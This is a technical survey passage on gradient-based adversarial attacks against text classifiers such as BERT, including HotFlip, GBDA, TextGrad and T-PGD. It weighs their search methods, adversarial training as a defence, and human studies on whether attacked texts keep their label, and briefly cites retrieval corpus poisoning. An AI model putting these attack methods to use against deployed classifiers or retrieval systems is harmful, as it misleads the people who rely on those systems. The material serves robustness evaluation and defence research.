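HotFlip was designed for models that read characters. An inserted character pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a series of swaps and add up the estimated effect of each swap on the loss. They divide the total by the length of the combined change vector, so that an insertion early in a long word doesn't score highly just because it alters many places.

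The attack was allowed to change up to 10% of the characters in each story from AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from "World", with a probability of 57%, to "Sci/Tech", with a probability of 95%.

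### Why a swap is a long jump

The next term in the Taylor expansion shows how the estimate can go wrong. With $d = e_b - e_a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives,

$$L(b) - L(a) = d \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + \dots$$

The first term grows in proportion to the distance, and the second grows with its square. Halving the step on an image therefore halves the predicted gain but cuts the leading error to a quarter. For text, the distance between $e_a$ and $e_b$ is fixed, so the step from one to the other can't be shortened to reduce the error.

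In a made-up two-class model, let one coordinate $e$ of one token's embedding determine the margin:

$$m = 1 - 3e + 2e^2$$

The original token is at 0, and the attacker may replace it with a token at 0.3 or one at 2. At 0, the margin falls at a rate of 3 and $1 - p_y$ is 0.269, so the loss rises at a rate of $3 \times 0.269 = 0.807$.

| Token at | Margin | Loss | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
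|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 1.00 | 0.31 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.56 | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.05 | +1.61 | −0.26 |

The estimate is almost exact for the near token but has the wrong sign for the far one. Moving to 2 lowers the linear part of the margin by 6 but raises the squared part by 8. An attacker who relies on the estimate therefore chooses the token at 2 and makes the model more confident in the right answer.

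Recomputing the gradient at 2 doesn't fix this attack. The loss there falls at a rate of 0.237 as $e$ rises, so the attacker should now lower $e$. The estimated gain is 0.47 for returning to 0 and 0.40 for going to 0.3, so the attacker returns to the original token, then jumps to 2 again, and never tries the token at 0.3.

A search that ignores the tokens can instead find an adversarial input that matches no token. The margin is lowest at $e = 0.75$, where it is −0.125, the loss is 0.76 and the model gives the wrong answer. The nearest token is at 0.3, and the model classifies it correctly. A continuous attack therefore succeeds even though none of the tokens is an adversarial example.

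These problems come from the step, not from cross-entropy. With two classes, the loss exceeds 0.69 exactly when the answer is wrong, and an attacker who lowered the margin directly would choose the same token.

The linear rule also tends to rank highest the tokens for which it is least reliable. Among tokens that lie in the same direction from $e_a$, it always ranks the furthest highest, where curvature can cause the largest error in the linear estimate. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give two more reasons to doubt the rule. Common network components such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have points where the gradient changes abruptly, and the embeddings of two synonyms may be far apart.

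A small edit to the text can also cause a large change in the model's internal representation. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their character-level network's representations of a word before and after one edit. After "past" became "pas!t", the words with the closest representations were "pasturing", "pasture", "pastor" and "Task". They selected examples in which the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so these show that such large changes happen but not how often.

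### How often the estimate is right

The most direct measurements of how well the gradient ranks word swaps come from tasks other than classification. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compares the gradient's ranking with the true ranking in attacks on dense retrieval, where a system finds documents by comparing vectors. The swap ranked first by gradient was the best one 9% of the time, and the best swap was in the top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands, random guessing would almost never do so well. The gradient is therefore useful for shortlisting swaps but unreliable for choosing the final one.

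*ADAPT* (2026) gives less reason to trust even the gradient's ranking of swaps. It studies how to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model, and it tests GCG, which uses the gradient to propose swaps and then tries them out. The swaps that improved the objective were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking. GCG normally draws its proposals from a shortlist at the top of that ranking, so this result is evidence about the order within the shortlist more than about whether the shortlist is well chosen. Tests of swaps chosen without the gradient also showed that the gradient's estimate favoured certain common tokens and undervalued others that improved the objective.

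For text classifiers, the best evidence is indirect. Lei and colleagues gave three search methods the same candidate words and compared their success against a convolutional network, which scores short windows of words. The first method chose words by the linear estimate alone. The second tried candidates with forward passes, one word at a time. The third, their own, used the size of the gradient to choose five positions, then tried combinations of candidates at those positions with forward passes. They tested the methods on three two-class tasks and let the attacks change up to 20% of the words.

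| Task | Linear estimate only | Forward passes only | Gradient for positions, forward passes for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Checking the words with forward passes at least doubled the success rate on every task. The combined method was the most successful and took about a quarter as long as forward passes alone, so the gradient seems much better for finding where to change a text than for choosing the replacement.

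The last column may make the combined method look better than it is. Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout on during the attack, so the network randomly ignored some of its units on every pass. They point out that this noise can hide the effect of replacing a single word, while replacing five words at once produces a clearer change.

Someone can also deliberately design a model to have misleading gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes text classifiers in which one component dominates the predictions, which stay accurate, and another dominates the gradients, which become misleading. A failed gradient attack on such a model is weak evidence of robustness, as it was for the image classifiers with very large logits.

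### Checking the estimate

The simplest remedy is to run the model on the most promising swaps. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) attacks language models this way. At each position it shortlists the 50 tokens with the largest estimated increase in loss, tries each one, and keeps whichever gives the highest loss. The original token is also an option, so a bad estimate can waste time but can't lower the loss. In the one-coordinate example, the attack finds the token at 0.3 if it shortlists two tokens, but if it shortlists one, it tries only the token at 2 and leaves the text unchanged.

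Re-scoring 50 tokens at each of 20 positions takes 1,000 forward passes, while the gradient estimate alone takes one forward and one backward pass. A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the best swap, but the number of forward passes grows in proportion to its length.

Another option is to take the gradient at a different point. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) replaces each word in turn with a mask token, the placeholder for a missing word, and uses the gradient there to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. This takes one gradient computation per position. Whether it helps depends on where the mask's embedding lies. If it were at 1 in the example, the estimate would rank the token at 0.3 above the one at 2, but if it were at 0.5, the token at 2 would rank higher again.

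### More than one edit

Changing a single token is often not enough. With $n$ positions, $V$ tokens and exactly $k$ edits, the number of possible texts is

$$\binom{n}{k}(V-1)^k$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose the positions, and the second counts the ways to fill them. For a text of 20 tokens:

| Edits | All 30,000 tokens allowed | 15 candidates per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 300 |
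| 2 | 170 billion | 42,750 |
| 3 | 31 million billion | 3.8 million |

Restricting the candidates makes the search much smaller, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of edits.

If the loss were linear, each position would have one best replacement with a fixed gain, and the attacker could choose the $k$ positions with the largest gains. But Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, even for some convex classifiers, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

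A common compromise is beam search, in which the attacker keeps the $b$ most promising texts at each stage and extends all of them, rather than following only the best edit. HotFlip computes a new gradient for each surviving text, so $r$ edits take about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. With ten surviving texts and three edits, that is about 30 of each. Scoring every extension exactly would take about 18 million forward passes for the 20-token text.

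Recomputing the gradient after each edit accounts for how earlier edits changed the model's response, but each new swap is still a large step. HotFlip also ranks a series of edits by adding up their estimates, so an early error stays in the total. The forward pass on each surviving text gives its true loss, which the attacker could use instead of that total without extra computation. In the tests on AG News, beam search did better than taking the single best edit at each step, especially when the model had to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

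### When a greedy search comes close to the best

A greedy search makes the best single change, keeps it, and then looks for the next. Lei and colleagues ask when this is good enough. They define $f(S)$ as the highest score for the attacker's chosen label that any replacements at the positions in $S$ can produce. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that adding a position to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside the first:

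$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \text{ and } i \notin Y$$

Adding positions can't lower the function's value, because the attacker can always leave a word unchanged. For such a function, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain with the same number of positions.

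Lei and colleagues claim diminishing returns for two kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network without dropout or a softmax layer. Its windows of words must not overlap, its final weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which processes words in order and carries a memory from one to the next. Its memory must be a single number, its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must never decrease and must flatten out as its input grows.

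The first claim seems to hold only when each window covers a single word. Suppose a filter reads two words at a time and the network keeps only its highest response. The first pair of words gives 0, the second pair gives 1.5, and replacing either word in the first pair adds 1. One replacement raises the first pair to 1, which leaves the maximum at 1.5. Both replacements raise the pair to 2 and so increase the maximum by 0.5. The second replacement therefore adds more after the first than it would alone, even though the example meets all the stated conditions. Because neither replacement helps by itself, greedy search might never make both.

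Practical classifiers are even further from meeting these conditions. The theorem allows only one hidden unit, but the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked has 512. An ordinary greedy search also keeps its earlier replacements fixed, whereas $f$ lets all of them change whenever a new position is added to the set.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the score, not the label. If the attacker needs to raise the score by 1.0 to change the label, and the best possible set of edits raises it by 1.2, greedy search is guaranteed only to raise it by at least 0.76. The theorem helps explain why greedy searches often work, but a tester can't use it to conclude from a failed search that no successful set of edits exists.

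### Optimising probabilities instead of tokens

An attacker can get small steps back by optimising the probability of each token instead of the token itself. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, do this with an attack called GBDA. For every position $i$, it holds one adjustable number $\Theta_{i,j}$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities $\pi_{i,j}$. The model then receives a weighted average of embeddings:

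$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{i,j}\, e_j$$

A tiny change in the probabilities causes a tiny change in this average, so the attacker can use an ordinary optimiser.

The weighted average need not resemble any token. In the one-coordinate example, a weight of 0.625 on the token at 0 and 0.375 on the token at 2 gives an average of 0.75. At that point the model is wrong and the loss is 0.76, so the attack appears to succeed. But a text drawn with those probabilities contains one token or the other, and the average loss over such texts is only 0.21, which is lower than the original text's loss.

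GBDA reduces this gap with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the numbers and divides them by a temperature before taking the softmax. At a low temperature, each draw puts almost all the weight on one token, chosen with nearly the intended probabilities, so the optimiser works with inputs close to real texts. Some gap remains, so after 100 rounds of optimisation Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 texts and stop at the first one that the model gets wrong.

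On AG News, they report that GBDA reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model used here as a news classifier, from 94.2% to 2.5%. (Their results table gives the accuracy before the attack as 95.1%.) An earlier attack that uses no gradients had reduced BERT's accuracy to 10.6%.

GBDA takes a lot of computation. For a text of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, it adjusts 1.2 million numbers, although a successful attack usually changes only a few words. Each example took about 20 seconds. The method can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. Its output tokens can also change when software converts them to text and back. For example, "jui" followed by "cy" may become "juic" followed by "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid the attack, and they measured all their accuracies after the conversion.

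GBDA was less effective in later tests. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, measured a success rate of 70.3% against BERT on AG News, whereas the original result corresponds to about 97%. They let the earlier attacks they tested change at most a quarter of the words. That limit could explain much of the difference, because Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, found that GBDA changed 45% of the words in short film reviews.

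TextGrad, the attack of Hou and colleagues, separates the question of where to edit from the question of what to insert. A number $z_i$ between 0 and 1 gives the probability of editing position $i$, and numbers $u_{i,j}$ give the probability of each candidate there. The candidates come from a language model that predicts plausible words for each position, so the attack has far fewer numbers to adjust than GBDA. One iteration works as follows:

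1. Draw 20 complete texts using the current probabilities.
2. Compute the attack loss and its gradient on each of these texts, and average the gradients.
3. Take a small step in the probabilities.
4. Project the result so that the $z_i$ add up to no more than the permitted number of edits and the $u_{i,j}$ at each position add up to 1.

This is projected gradient descent on probabilities, and the model only ever sees real tokens.

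GBDA and TextGrad both still use the swap estimate. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a token's probability in GBDA is $e_j \cdot g$, the same product that HotFlip uses to rank tokens. In TextGrad, this product is multiplied by the edit variable for that position. HotFlip swaps the whole token at once based on the estimate, whereas these attacks shift a little probability, take the gradient again at other inputs, and correct course if the first estimate was wrong.

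The correction seems to help a lot. Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with a greedy search over the same candidate words, on five datasets and three language models. TextGrad had the higher success rate in all 15 combinations, by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Part of this advantage may come from repeated attempts, since they also report that random restarts made the attack stronger.

TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per example on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. GBDA took 11.44 seconds, and three common attacks that don't use gradients took between 1.0 and 1.7 seconds. On the same dataset, HotFlip's success rates for the three models were 56%, 23% and 18%, while TextGrad's were 94%, 96% and 94%. The two attacks used different candidate words, so the estimate accounts for only part of that gap.

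### Moving through hidden states

Yuan and colleagues argue that a one-off token swap can break the assumption that the loss is locally linear, so their attack, T-PGD, adds a small continuous perturbation to the embeddings and updates it with many short gradient steps. After each step, it passes the perturbed embeddings through the first layers of a local BERT model. BERT's existing decoder for predicting missing words then turns the resulting hidden states into text.

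At first the perturbation is too small to change any word in the decoded text. T-PGD continues from the perturbed embeddings rather than those of the decoded text, so the small steps accumulate until a word changes. HotFlip has no such intermediate points. Once a word changes, T-PGD submits the new text to the attacked model if it is closer in meaning to the original than earlier candidates were. The gradient comes entirely from the local model, and T-PGD uses only the attacked model's final answer.

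To test whether the gradient mattered, Yuan and colleagues replaced it with random noise of the same mean and variance. These are the success rates on SST-2:

| Model under attack | With the gradient | With random noise |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.00% | 47.48% |
| RoBERTa | 94.75% | 56.59% |
| ALBERT | 93.59% | 51.36% |
| XLNet | 97.29% | 49.94% |

The gradient makes a large difference, even though it comes from another model. But even without the gradient, the decoder finds many adversarial examples when random noise disturbs its input, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that the gradient guided the search well.

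The decoding step is also the weak point, because the gradient raises the loss at the perturbed embeddings, but the decoded text may not have a high loss. In the one-coordinate example, the search would reach 0.75, but a decoder that picked the nearest token would return the one at 0.3, which the model classifies correctly. T-PGD therefore has to try many decoded texts. Against XLNet on SST-2, it used 211 queries per text, while a leading attack without gradients used 67.

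The decoded text must also stay close to the original. T-PGD adds a term to its loss that rewards accurate reconstruction. Removing that term raised the success rate against BERT to 100% but lowered the automatic similarity score from 0.92 to 0.79. Even with the term, three human judges agreed with the original label on only 68% of the modified sentences, compared with 92% of unmodified ones. Some of the reported successes are therefore probably texts whose true label had changed.

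### Adversarial training on embeddings

The gap between embeddings and text also affects defences. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2017) train text classifiers by perturbing word embeddings. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that this method doesn't produce real text. A perturbed vector corresponds to text only if it exactly matches another token's embedding.

How well this training matches real attacks depends on the size of the perturbation. If every other token is further from the original than the perturbation limit, the training covers no possible swap. In the one-coordinate model, perturbations of up to 0.25 from the original token reach neither of the others. Perturbations of up to 1 include the token at 0.3, but also the stretch between 0.5 and 1, where the model is wrong and no token exists. Training then tries to correct errors that no text can cause. A model that resists every perturbation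 up to a certain distance also resists all swaps within that distance, so the method can protect a model, but it may require much more robustness than necessary.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training on perturbed embeddings with training on HotFlip's modified texts, after adapting the method of Miyato and colleagues to characters:

| Training | Error on clean text | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
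| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip texts | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The comparison favours HotFlip because the last model was trained on the same kind of edit that the test used. In a broader test on SST-2 by Hou and colleagues, a BERT classifier with ordinary training was 6.0% accurate under attack by TextGrad. Four training methods that perturb continuous representations raised this to between 6.5% and 10.2%, and training on texts generated by TextGrad raised it to 50.6%.

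Here too, the best-performing method had been trained against the attack used in the test. But it also kept 27.6% accuracy under BERT-Attack, which wasn't used in its training, compared with 9.3% to 14.7% for the four embedding methods. As its robustness improved, its accuracy on clean sentences fell from 93.1% to 80.4%.

### Images made of tokens

The difficulty so far could come from using tokens at all or from the lack of small steps between them. Some recent image models let us separate these explanations. They use a discrete image tokeniser, which computes vectors from the pixels, then replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list called a codebook. The result is a sequence of tokens, as in a text model, but the attacker can still change the pixels by tiny amounts.

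The replacement step, called quantisation, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a small movement usually leaves the nearest codebook entry unchanged. An attacker can get around this with a straight-through estimate, which computes the true tokens on the forward pass and treats quantisation as changing nothing on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is formally wrong, like HotFlip's estimate for a distant token, but the attacker can use it to change the pixels slightly and then recompute it.

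Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked four such tokenisers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions. In one setup, the system turned the tokens back into an image for a classifier to diagnose. In the other, a simple classifier read the quantised vectors directly. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

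An attack that followed the gradient of the diagnostic loss back through the whole first arrangement reduced the average AUC for every tokeniser from 0.85–0.95 to 0.005 or less. The attack was limited to changes of 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is one brightness level. Discrete tokens therefore don't prevent a gradient attack when the attacker can make small changes to the input before tokenisation.

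The same perturbed images did much less damage in the second arrangement, where the AUC stayed between 0.74 and 0.78. But the attack had followed the gradient of the other classifier's loss, and Loughzali and colleagues did not report an attack that used this one's, so the result doesn't show that reading the tokens directly is safer.

Two further attacks used no diagnostic labels and pushed the vectors towards different codebook entries. The first stopped rewarding movement once a token changed, while the second kept pushing. On MedITok, a tokeniser trained on medical images, both changed about 99% of the tokens, but the second moved the vectors about twice as far. The AUC for reading the tokens directly fell from 0.919 to 0.868 with the first attack and to 0.239 with the second. Each result comes from only 256 images per dataset, without confidence intervals, but a difference this large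 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The number of changed tokens was thus a poor guide to the harm. It can also be a poor guide in text attacks that limit the number of edits, because one swap can move the input a short or long way through the embedding space. The text attacker, however, has no pixels underneath the tokens to adjust, and has to choose among the swaps possible with the vocabulary.

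## Which changes leave the meaning and the label intact

Many of the swaps that a vocabulary allows change what a text means. Attacks on images mostly avoid this problem. Testers typically choose a perturbation set in which every image has the same true label as the original, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. The ranking takes its limits on how much each pixel can change from earlier work, which set them low enough that the label should stay the same.

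This premise makes it harmless to raise the loss without limit. If every permitted image still shows a cat, then any other answer from the model is an error. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy may miss some errors, as the linear counterexample showed, but every error found is real. The premise is usually false for text, because some permitted changes alter the correct label.

### An invented film review

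Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker may change the last word of "The film was great".

| Last word | Probability of "positive" | Loss on "positive" | Model's answer | Careful reader's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great (original) | 0.98 | 0.02 | Positive | Positive |
| good | 0.95 | 0.05 | Positive | Positive |
| grate | 0.30 | 1.20 | Negative | Positive |
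| terrible | 0.01 | 4.61 | Negative | Negative |

Only "grate" gives a valid adversarial text, meaning one that fools the classifier but that a careful reader would still give the original label, because readers recognise the misspelling. An attacker who maximises the loss chooses "terrible", and the model labels the resulting text correctly. The attack software still records a success because it compares the model's answer with the stored label "positive".

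A different loss wouldn't help, because with two classes the hard margin, the complement loss and cross-entropy all rank the four words in the same order. A better search wouldn't help either, because "terrible" has the highest loss in the set.

The general argument has three premises:

1. The perturbation set contains texts whose true label differs from the original's.
2. A good classifier confidently gives these texts their new label, so their loss on the old label is high.
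3. When a good classifier gets a text with an unchanged label wrong, it is usually less confident, so the loss is lower.

The text with the highest loss therefore tends to be one whose correct label has changed, although a classifier can also be extremely confident in the wrong label for a text whose only change is a harmless misspelling.

The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. A poor classifier that barely responds to the word "terrible" might give "positive" a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51, and the attacker would then choose "grate" and find a real error. A better classifier might give "positive" a probability of only 0.001 for the "terrible" review, for a loss of 6.91, and also classify the "grate" review correctly. The attacker would then choose "terrible", even though the classifier is right that the edited review is negative. If every review has a permitted edit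 that reverses its sentiment, a perfect classifier would score 0% robust accuracy under a thorough attack, even though it has no valid adversarial texts.

Robust accuracy can look too low when the attack produces invalid texts, and it looks too high when the attack is weak. Removing invalid texts after the attack doesn't fully correct the result. If the attacker returns only "terrible" and a reader rejects it, the tester might conclude that the model has no weakness on this review, although the attacker could have found "grate" by continuing the search.

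### Why text has no safe distance

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) propose four criteria for a good adversarial text: it fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads fluently and keeps the original label. For images, they argue, resemblance is enough to preserve the label, because a picture that still looks like the original panda shows a panda. It isn't enough for text, because an attacker can change the label by replacing "amazing" with "awful" or inserting "not". They point out that without the label criterion, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial.

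Limiting the number of word edits doesn't reliably separate changes that keep the sentiment from changes that reverse it. Changing "The film was great" to "The film was terrible" takes one edit, while paraphrasing it as "I enjoyed this movie enormously" takes five, so any limit that permits the paraphrase also permits the reversal. Limiting character edits has a similar problem, since "the plot is now clear" and "the plot is not clear" differ by one letter.

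In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define a fully reliable distance as one that places every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding the closest labelled example, and would need only one example per class.

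The proof covers images as well as text. But an attacker only needs a set of changes that leave the label intact and include some that the model gets wrong, not a distance this good. A small limit on how much each pixel can change usually provides such a set for images, but limiting the number of edits may not do so for text, because even a single edit can reverse the label.

Preserving the meaning is also different from preserving the label. Changing "The film was great" to "The play was great" alters the meaning but not the sentiment. Morris, Lifland and colleagues give an example of the reverse in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). If the task is to tell modern English from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the label. Surveys that ask readers about meaning can therefore give very different results from surveys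 that ask for the label.

### Asking readers about meaning

Papers that introduce attacks often report good results with human readers. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which uses a genetic algorithm to choose word swaps, reports that people still classified the modified texts correctly. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduce TextFooler, which replaces important words one at a time with words that have similar embeddings. They say that it preserves the meaning, the grammar and the label that people give.

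Morris and colleagues re-examined both attacks. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten judgements of each on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The judges saw the original and modified texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

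They argue that earlier surveys got better results partly because those surveys asked whether the two texts were similar. People tend to call two long texts similar if they differ by only a few words, even when those words reverse the meaning. One of TextFooler's edits turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The judges often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. An average near 3 could also come from a mixture of good and bad edits, so we can't infer from it what share of the attacks is valid.

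Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tried to estimate that share for four attacks on BERT. They showed workers 100 word swaps from each attack, each in a short stretch of text, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the swap preserved the text's meaning. Five workers rated each swap. The table gives the share of swaps with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

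| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap is acceptable. They estimate the valid share as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^i$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $v$ is the share of acceptable swaps. With TextFooler's 24%, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps 5.8%, and a text with three swaps 1.4%. Averaging over the number of words that the attacks really changed gives about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

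The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. If acceptable swaps cluster in the same texts, more texts are valid than the formula gives. In the extreme case where the swaps in each text are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, TextFooler's valid share could be around 24% instead of 4%. Hauser and colleagues expect the true share to be lower than the formula gives, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with many changes, even if each change is acceptable alone.

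Their pilot also shows how much such ratings depend on the instructions. Many workers at first agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. The researchers then added an example to explain the difference.

### Asking readers for the label

For the largest of these surveys, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 people to judge texts from nine word-swapping attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant labelled five modified and five unmodified texts, without seeing the original of any modified one. Later in the questionnaire, participants compared modified texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

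| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unmodified texts | 88.8% | – |

Readers gave 28% of the modified texts a different label from the original. The attacks didn't cause all of these disagreements, because readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unmodified texts. The difference of about 17 percentage points is a better measure of the damage. For the last four attacks in the list, the difference from unmodified texts was not statistically significant.

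The 55.4% for BAE and CLARE is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Either these attacks reverse the sentiment of many texts, or they make the texts too garbled to have one. The labels alone can't distinguish these cases, because the questionnaire offered only "positive" and "negative". But participants rated the texts from both attacks as slightly clearer than average and their meaning as the least well preserved, which suggests that the attacks did reverse the sentiment of many texts.

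Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave 86% of its texts the original label. The datasets differ, but the gap is probably mainly due to the first study measuring meaning and the second measuring labels. A review can lose many details and remain clearly positive. The distinction matters even more for AG News, one of the two datasets that Hauser and colleagues used, because its labels are the topics of news stories. A football report with several badly chosen words is still about sport. Even if the 4% estimate is right about meaning, it therefore greatly overstates how often attacks change the label.

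Xu and colleagues also asked for the label and allowed the answer "cannot tell". They collected judgements of texts from three attacks (HotFlip, TextFooler and TYC), each at a weaker and a stronger setting. For each attack and setting, they sampled 50 texts, half originally positive and half originally negative. They conclude that all three attacks achieve a higher success rate by preserving sentiment less well, in effect cheating by reversing it.

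Their evidence for the trade-off is mixed. For HotFlip and TextFooler, they report that readers agreed with the original sentiment more often at the stronger setting. With 50 texts per setting, each text counts for two percentage points, so the difference could be noise. The survey's evidence that attacks change labels is better than its evidence that stronger attacks change them more often.

All four surveys tested word swaps in English, against BERT or smaller models. Results ranged from 55% to 88% across attacks, so the averages are a poor guide to any new attack, and a tester has to check the texts it produces.

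### Synonym lists

The usual response to these findings is to restrict the permitted changes, most directly by allowing only synonyms, which would exclude "terrible" from the film review. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, but Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that it ignores that most words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", the word "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a reasonable replacement. WordNet also lists "urge", which is a synonym of "recommend" only in another sense.

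Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on AG News. Only 20.2% used a synonym for the word's sense in context, while 75.4% used a synonym for another of its senses. Most of the rest changed the form of the same word, such as a verb's tense. These figures depend on software that identifies each word's sense. A synonym for the wrong sense may also leave the topic of a news story unchanged.

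Other attacks take candidate replacements from an embedding space or a language model. Chiang and Lee checked the top 30 candidates for each word. In an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together, an average of 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense. When BERT filled in the blank left by the original word, the average was 0.08, and the candidates sometimes included antonyms, since "great" and "terrible" fit equally well in "The film was ___". TextGrad also draws its candidates from a language model, so it needs some other safeguard against reversing the meaning.

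WordNet may leave out some suitable replacements, so these counts are probably too pessimistic. But a much stricter synonym list would exclude "grate", the one valid adversarial word in the film example.

### Similarity thresholds

Most attacks therefore start with a long list of candidates and filter it by similarity. One filter compares the embeddings of the old and new words, and another compares the embeddings of the whole text before and after the change. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

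The word filter excludes antonyms well if it uses the adjusted embedding space. Chiang and Lee measured how well a threshold separates synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of replacement, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is random. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, so a higher threshold favours swaps like "film" to "films" over real synonyms.

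The sentence filter is much less sensitive. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news story with their antonyms, the similarity fell about as slowly as it did with synonyms. Even replacing words with random common ones usually left the similarity above 0.80, and attacks often set the threshold at around 0.85 or lower. A sentence encoder gives similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, and an attack leaves most words unchanged. BAE required a similarity of 0.936, yet its swaps got the worst ratings in the survey by Hauser and colleagues.

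TextFooler's sentence filter also had a flaw in how it was applied. After each swap, the attack compared the new text with the previous version instead of the original. Its threshold of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so after two swaps the text could be 57 degrees from the original, with a similarity of only 0.54. Hauser and colleagues corrected this and then raised the thresholds:

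| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Comparing with the original made more difference than any later increase in the thresholds, so the attack's reported success depended heavily on an implementation detail unrelated to its search or its loss.

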